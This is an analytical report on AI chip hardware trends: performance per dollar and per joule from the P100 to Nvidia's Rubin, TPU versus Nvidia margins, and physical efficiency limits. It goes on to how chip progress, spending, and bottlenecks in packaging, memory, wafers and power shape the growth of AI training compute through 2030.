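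Transistors account for little of this gain. Blackwell has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, so it has only 2.5 times as many per dollar. The remaining factor of about 15 came from getting more work out of each transistor, through tensor cores, faster clocks and FP4. The GB300's FP4 speed raises its score even after the adjustment for bits. In FP16 alone, the GB300 is about 118 times as fast as the P100 and 21 times as fast per dollar, which means speed per dollar doubled every two years.

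### Peak speed and real prices

The study uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. In an earlier report, Epoch AI estimated that chips reach 20 to 70 percent of their peak speed in AI training. SemiAnalysis gives higher estimates of about 90 percent for TPUs and 70 to 80 percent for GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). If those estimates are right, comparing peak speeds understates the TPU's advantage by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

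Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can matter more when a model is generating text. Epoch AI has built an index that includes both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Using peak speed to measure capacity for this work would therefore understate its growth by a further factor of about 1.8.

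Prices can change without any change in the technology. The study prices the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Together with general inflation, that cut raised the chip's performance per dollar by a quarter. The study also uses one typical price per chip, although large customers negotiate their own, and it leaves out the cost of servers, networks, buildings and electricity.

### How much of the TPU's advantage is margin?

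In one study, Google's TPU v6e offered 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200 at the end of 2025. But the GB200's price includes Nvidia's profit, while the TPU's price includes none for Google. The study based the TPU's price on what Google pays Broadcom, the company that arranges production, so it does include Broadcom's profit.

For the cost of making each chip, the table uses the middle of the range estimated by Epoch AI. The last two columns are in trillions of bit-operations per second.

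| Chip | Price | Manufacturing cost | Performance per dollar of price | Performance per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $37,000 | $6,400 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | $1,750 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | $12,000 | $5,050 | 3.1 | 7.3 |

Measured by manufacturing cost, the v6e's lead over the GB200 falls from 3.3-fold to 1.35-fold, and Ironwood's falls from 2.8-fold to 1.2-fold. Margins would therefore explain a factor of about 2.5 in the v6e's lead. These figures probably overstate Nvidia's margin, because the $6,400 manufacturing cost is for a GPU alone, while the GB200's price also includes a share of a CPU.

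A second method uses the companies' usual gross margins, the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch AI puts these at about 75 percent for Nvidia and 60 percent for Broadcom. At those margins, Nvidia charges four times its production costs and Broadcom 2.5 times, so the difference explains a factor of only 1.6. Across the two methods, margins account for a factor of between 1.6 and 2.5 in the v6e's 3.3-fold lead, or between two fifths and three quarters of the gap when measured in doublings.

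Total spending also suggests that margins on AI chips are high. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips made by four designers in 2025 cost about $53 billion. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on all the chips in the price study, which would make the average margin about 73 percent. This is only a rough check because the two groups of chips don't match exactly.

Google claims that each Ironwood chip costs it 44 percent less to own than each chip in a GB200 server. Since Ironwood has about 92 percent of the GB200's FP8 speed, Google would get 1.65 times as much speed per dollar, well below the 2.8-fold lead in purchase price. Other companies should see a smaller advantage. Epoch AI notes that counting only what Google pays its suppliers was a fair comparison while Google was the sole direct customer, but Google began selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic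 in 2026.

### Why earlier estimates were slower

In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in AI, and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general. It later said leading AI chips were becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which is a doubling every 2.6 years.

The 2023 estimate compared 33 chips by their FP32 performance, so it left out tensor cores and shorter number formats. It used mostly launch prices and weighted all chips equally, regardless of sales. For leading data-centre GPUs, Epoch AI has also divided the price of a complete Nvidia server by its eight GPUs, giving a per-GPU price that includes equipment the 2026 study excludes.

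FP32 speed has become a poor measure of AI chips' performance. The GB300 performs about 80 trillion FP32 operations per second, compared with 10.6 trillion for the P100 nine years earlier, but its FP32 speed per dollar is only about a third higher. The 2023 trend was much faster partly because it included consumer graphics cards, which are cheap and good at FP32. Its best performer per dollar was an AMD gaming card.

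The real rate may not have changed much, since the 2023 estimate's interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years overlaps with the new one's 1.4 to 2.3 years. The new method is better for estimating how much computation AI companies get for their money, because it is based on what they bought.

### Operations per joule

The number of operations computers performed per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that, according to figures cited in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. The slowdown came around the time Dennard scaling was failing.

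AI chips have improved faster than this, at least by some measures. In 2023 Epoch AI found that their FP32 performance per watt doubled every three years. It based each chip's power use on its thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. This is a reasonable estimate for chips that run almost constantly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported a doubling every two years for the leading GPUs and TPUs, and its *AI energy use* still gave a rate of roughly 40 percent a year in 2026.

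Rubin fits that trend only if the number format changes. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, put its maximum power at 2,300 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. Dividing peak speed by maximum power gives:

| Formats compared | H100 (trillion operations per joule) | Rubin (trillion operations per joule) | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 on both | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 times | 5% |
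| FP8 on both | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.7 times | 28% |
| FP8 on the H100, FP4 on Rubin | 2.8 | 15.2 | 5.4 times | 52% |

At 40 percent a year, the gain over four years would have been 3.8-fold. In FP16, Rubin at full power may be slightly less efficient than Blackwell, which performs between 1.8 and 2.5 trillion operations per joule at 1,000 to 1,400 watts. Nvidia widened Rubin's tensor cores only for FP8 and FP4, so FP16 is the least favorable measure of Rubin's efficiency.

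Customers can limit Rubin to 1,800 watts, the setting Nvidia considers most efficient. The higher setting raises a rack's power use by 20 percent but its performance by much less. If Rubin ran just as fast at the lower limit, it would reach 2.2 trillion FP16 operations per joule, still a gain of only 12 percent a year over the H100.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of buying and running a chip. Running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of its 2023 price. But a data centre with a fixed power supply can add computing capacity only by doing more computation per joule. Hsiao (2026) observes in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia now presents electricity, rather than silicon, as the scarce resource in its marketing.

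Nvidia rates Rubin for whole sites as well as single chips. It says a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ FP4 operations per second. That is 14 trillion operations per joule, only 8 percent below the figure for the chip alone. If every GPU drew 2,300 watts, the GPUs would use 92 megawatts and leave 8 for CPUs, networking and cooling. Nvidia is therefore probably assuming that the GPUs' power is limited or that they do not all peak at once.

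Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) reports that Rubin racks handled up to 30 times as much AI-agent work per megawatt as GB300 racks in Nvidia's own tests. Rubin's peak FP4 speed per watt is only about 1.4 times the GB300's, so most of that gain must come from memory, networking, software and the choice of test. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives Nvidia's range as 10 to 30 times, with the largest gains where each user gets the fastest responses. Those gains matter to a company selling fast responses, but they don't measure how efficiently the chip does arithmetic.

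### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. This lowers the entropy of the memory, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. The minimum heat per bit is

E = k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

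Ordinary arithmetic erases information because the inputs can't be recovered from the result. For example, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12. Rubin uses about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FP4 operation, enough to erase 23 million bits at Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. If a four-bit operation erased 30 bits, the limit would allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, nearly 800,000 times as many as Rubin performs.

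### The ceiling for present transistors

Transistors can't work reliably near Landauer's limit. At the minimum energy, random thermal motion would keep flipping bits, so each switch needs at least 10 to 100 times as much. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, which Landauer's limit doesn't include.

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated a more practical ceiling in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. They divided the energy of a four-bit operation into two parts:

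- switching = energy per switch × number of switches
- wiring = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage².

The estimate leaves out leakage because modern transistors can keep it very small. The number of switches per operation is based on a simple four-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. Around a tenth of them switch in any one operation, which gives a minimum of 30. Control circuits could raise the number to 3,000.

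| Quantity | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 |

The middle values give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for switching and slightly more for wiring, which together allow roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values from the ranges. In each combination, the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total, so their central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

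Rubin's 15.2 trillion FP4 operations per joule would have to rise about 310-fold to reach this ceiling. In FP16, the remaining gain is about 170-fold for Rubin and about 207-fold for the H100. Rubin's gap is wider in FP4 because the calculation assumes that an ideal FP4 operation takes a sixteenth of the energy of an FP16 one, whereas Rubin is only 8.75 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16.

If chips improved by 40 percent a year, they would close these gaps in 15 to 17 years. At 28 percent a year, the rate for FP8 from the H100 to Rubin, closing the FP4 gap would take 23 years. The ceiling also assumes that circuits lose the energy stored in their wires each time they switch. Reversible circuits, which would recover much of that energy and avoid erasing information, could in principle exceed both this ceiling and Landauer's limit, but they would require very different chips.

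Even if chips were free, the price of electricity would limit how much computing a dollar could buy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10²² FP16 operations at the ceiling on energy efficiency. An H100 bought for $26,000 and run at its peak speed for five years performs about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of its price, or about 1/1,700 as many.

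## What better chips contribute to AI training compute

The computing used to train leading AI models has grown far faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Chip performance per dollar takes 1.7 years to double. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more on additional chips and longer training runs.

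### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. They lose the rest mainly while waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days. At their FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The run took about 4 × 10²⁵, so utilisation was about 41 percent.

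Suppose a developer now trains a model in FP8 on 100,000 Rubin GPUs for 90 days (7.78 million seconds), at 40 percent utilisation:

100,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ = 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is about 11 times the compute of the largest known run, which according to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5 × 10²⁶, and 136 times the compute of Llama 3.1. Of the increase over Llama 3.1, the number of chips accounts for a factor of 6.25, the longer run for 1.25, and the speed of each chip for 17.7. Much of the gain in speed comes from the shorter number format and Rubin's second die, so comparing chip with chip overstates what better hardware contributes. A fairer test is how much more computing the same money buys.

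### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Multiplied by the growth in performance per dollar, this gives roughly the fivefold growth in training compute. In logarithms, or doublings, the shares are:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 3.5 times | 1.81 | 76% |
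| Performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 0.58 | 24% |
| Both | 5.2 times | 2.38 | 100% |

Better chips supply about a quarter of the growth on this calculation, but the 1.49 comes from chips sold between 2023 and 2025, while the fivefold trend starts in 2020. Epoch AI's summary doesn't give a period for the 3.5 or define cost. If cost meant the purchase price of the chips, running them for longer would add nothing to it, and the growth in training duration, about 1.4-fold a year, would have to be multiplied in as well. The product would then be 7.3, well above the measured trend. The calculation works only if the cost resembles rent, so that running the same chips twice as long costs twice as much.

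Another mismatch is that training compute includes the gain from shorter number formats, but the measure of performance per dollar does not. Moving from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubles the operations per dollar. Spread over five years, one such doubling adds 15 percent a year and would raise the chips' share to about a third. Using an older Epoch AI estimate of hardware progress, 1.35-fold a year, would instead lower the share to just under a fifth.

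Another Epoch AI analysis splits the growth since 2018 into the terms of the training-compute formula, without using prices. The speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of training by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips accounted for just over a quarter of the growth, more chips for two fifths and longer runs for a third. Utilisation may have risen by about 10 percent a year, but only 22 models had usable estimates.

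The two methods agree on about a quarter partly by luck. The first counts only the part of a chip's extra speed that its higher price doesn't explain, while the second counts all of it. Both also come from the same organisation and use overlapping data. Rubin's FP16 speed is four times the H100's after four years, the same 1.41-fold growth a year, but one of those two doublings came from adding a second die. If that pattern held for the whole period, improvements to each die would have supplied only about an eighth of the growth in training compute.

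### If spending levels off

If the budget for the largest run stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. It would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months, and a tenfold increase would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4.

The slowdown would be gradual for a company that kept its yearly spending on chips constant, because it would still have its old chips. Suppose its computing capacity has been tripling every year, so that two thirds of it is less than a year old. If the company then keeps spending the same amount each year, and each year's chips provide 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar as the previous year's, the first year's purchases roughly double its capacity. Capacity grows 1.7-fold in the second year and 1.6-fold in the third, and the growth rate approaches 1.49-fold a year if the company retires no chips. It could also move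 chips to training from experiments or from serving users.

Longer training runs can't make up the difference for long. A developer who waits before starting a run can use better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms need about a third as much computing each year for the same result, and combines this with hardware progress of 1.35-fold. A run that starts a year later then gets 3 × 1.35, or 4.05, times as much from the same budget. For a model due on a fixed date, a run of L years achieves an amount proportional to

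L ÷ 4.05^L,

which is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the two rates widens the answer to between 6 and 14 months. At the recent growth of 1.4-fold a year, the longest runs would reach the limit around 2027. The argument assumes that a developer can't easily improve a run once it has started, but Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips midway. If run lengths stop growing and nothing replaces them, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

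### Why training can't outgrow the supply of chips

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Some of the data suggest a further slowdown, though this could be chance or a lull before sales of Rubin chips begin to appear in the figures.

Better chips matter more to this total than to the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth in capital spending by the largest cloud companies at about 70 percent a year. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar gives 2.5, the growth in sales. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore account for over two fifths of the growth in the world's supply, compared with a quarter of the growth in training compute. The industry's total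 spending can't rise as fast as the budget for a single run, which started from a much smaller base.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of computing power only by using a larger share of it. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. Grok 4's training compute would take about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, or roughly 1 percent of the operating total. If runs of a fixed length kept growing fivefold a year while the operating stock grew 2.5-fold, the share needed for a run would double each year, reaching 64 percent after six years and passing 100 percent in the seventh.

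Any one company reaches the limit sooner, because it has rivals and must also serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Roughly half of the capacity in 2025 went to serving users, and the rest covered both experiments and training. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI chips. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 80 percent within five years.

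According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on computing was still growing quickly in November 2026, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### What limits the supply

A better chip can ease a shortage in one respect and aggravate it in another.

| Bottleneck | How better chips help | How they add to the problem |
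|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Denser dies do more work per package area | Larger packages use more area each |
| HBM | Less memory per operation in short formats | More memory per chip |
| Leading-edge wafers | More operations per wafer | Demand moves to the newest nodes |
| Electricity | Less energy per operation | More power per dollar spent |
| Construction time | More computing in each building | Higher demands on power and cooling |

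Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that the bottleneck eased as TSMC expanded. Packaging supply has since tightened again. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's C.C. Wei discussed the shortage with investors in July 2026, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS was still short in September. TrendForce estimates that TSMC's capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, with another 50,000 to 60,000 from outside partners, and expects the shortage to start easing by 2027.

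TSMC's own CoWoS packaging capacity could reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to market reports in Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. But equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Packages are also growing, from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 14 in 2028. A wafer holds at most two fifths as many packages at the larger size, so processing more wafers may not increase the number of packages.

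Memory became the tightest constraint in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three major suppliers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 percent of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Shorter number formats relieve the shortage much more than better transistors do. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and Rubin has 288, but to match the computing power of one H100, Rubin needs about 33 gigabytes if both chips use FP8 and 71 if both use FP16.

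Wafer supply was less of a constraint, because AI chips took only about 11 percent of leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025 and their designers could outbid makers of phones and PCs. Rubin's move to the N3 family adds demand at a node already in short supply. TSMC made 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't fill its orders, according to supply-chain sources in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), who expected prices to rise by up to 15 percent. The shortage matters more than the price, because logic dies make up only about 13 percent of a chip's component costs and a 15 percent rise would increase those costs by about 2 percent. Rubin eases the shortage somewhat, since each of its dies does 4.4 times the FP8 work and twice the FP16 work of an H100 die.

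All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run, including cooling and other equipment, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year and energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the energy needed for training still grows 3.6-fold a year. Performance per dollar has been growing slightly faster than performance per watt, so a fixed budget buys chips that draw about 6 percent more power each year. A company saves electricity by buying newer chips if it has a fixed amount of computing to do, but it needs more if it spends its whole budget.

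Construction takes the longest to speed up. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. New chips can increase an existing site's computing power without new buildings, if the power supply and cooling suit them. But a large enough expansion requires new chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that these take four to five years to build.

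### Linking chips, and the largest data centre

When chips get faster but the connections between them don't, training speeds up by less than the chips do. In training, different chips process different batches of text and then combine their gradients. Suppose each step takes 20 seconds of calculation followed by 5 seconds of exchanging gradients. Chips that calculate twice as fast cut the step from 25 seconds to 15, a speedup of 1.67 times. Dividing the same calculation among twice as many chips doesn't shorten the exchange either, and may lengthen it.

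The problem is greater between data centres. Epoch AI considers a model with 16 trillion weights whose 8-bit gradients have to cross a link of 51.2 terabits per second twice:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds.

Distance adds much less delay, since two trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre take about 0.11 seconds. Developers can shorten the transfer by adding fibre and switches. At the 4 to 20 petabits per second Epoch AI considered achievable by 2030, it would take less than a tenth of a second. Training across several sites is therefore possible, but it depends on networking equipment that has little to do with transistor density.

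The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s and that its computing equipment has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 megawatts, behind Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The ranking can change within weeks, and about one in five power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

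If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, it would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FP16 operations, nine times as many as Grok 4's training. In practice, Anthropic and SpaceXAI's coding product Cursor also use the site. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Combined with the 1.4-fold annual growth in the length of training runs, this means the compute a single site can put into one run has grown 4.6-fold a year, nearly matching the fivefold trend. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

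### The 2024 projection

In 2024 Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. It expected power to be the first limit and chip production the second.

| | Projection in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's CoWoS capacity | about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, at 60% growth a year | 120,000–140,000 |
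| Largest data-centre campus | 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 | 1.2 gigawatts |
| Leading-edge wafers | not the main limit | N3 and N2 both short |
| Largest training run | fourfold growth a year | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (largest known) |

Packaging, data centres and the supply of chips are all ahead of the projection. Epoch AI estimated that a run of that size would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that one developer could obtain that many only if the world had about 100 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total sold will pass 100 million during 2027. The study underestimated the risk of a wafer shortage, but so far the shortage has not kept chip supply below the projection.

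The size of training runs is harder to check. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 400 times the size of the one for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. At fourfold growth a year, runs would reach that size in 4.3 years, in late 2029. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. A developer may already have done a larger run than Grok 4's without publishing the figure, and the growth of data centres shows only that developers could have done one.

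### What this means for forecasts of AI

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the growth in computing, investment and energy will probably continue to 2030. It names investor sentiment, regulation and supply bottlenecks as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also says the trend could break if AI research is automated. Events since 2024 support the forecast for the next year or two, because the sites for the next training runs are already under construction.

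The main reason to expect a slowdown is money. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is on course for $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that this spending would exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings for the rest. Once leading developers use most of the available chips, increasing training compute fourfold a year would require total spending to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion, spending would reach $7 trillion after two years, or around 7 percent of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

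Longer construction times could slow growth even if investors remain willing to fund it. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing stock adds about a year between planning and use, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to 2035. The delay isn't fixed, since xAI built its first Colossus in 122 days, and it isn't yet visible in OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. It would then double every 16 to 21 months, close to the 1.7 years (about 20 months) it would take with better chips alone.

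Others expect better algorithms to matter more than either chips or money. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, with a range of two to six, which is nearly three times as many doublings as performance per dollar contributes. Training compute grows faster, at fivefold a year, so on the central estimate algorithms matter more than better chips but less than chips and spending together. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models not trained to reason. This suggests that a new method can speed up progress without faster growth in training compute, although reasoning models also use more computing for each answer.

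If spending stopped growing but algorithms and chips kept improving at their recent rates, what a training budget could achieve would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, compared with 15-fold now. Better algorithms would account for nearly three quarters of that growth. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Slower growth in computing could therefore slow progress in algorithms too.
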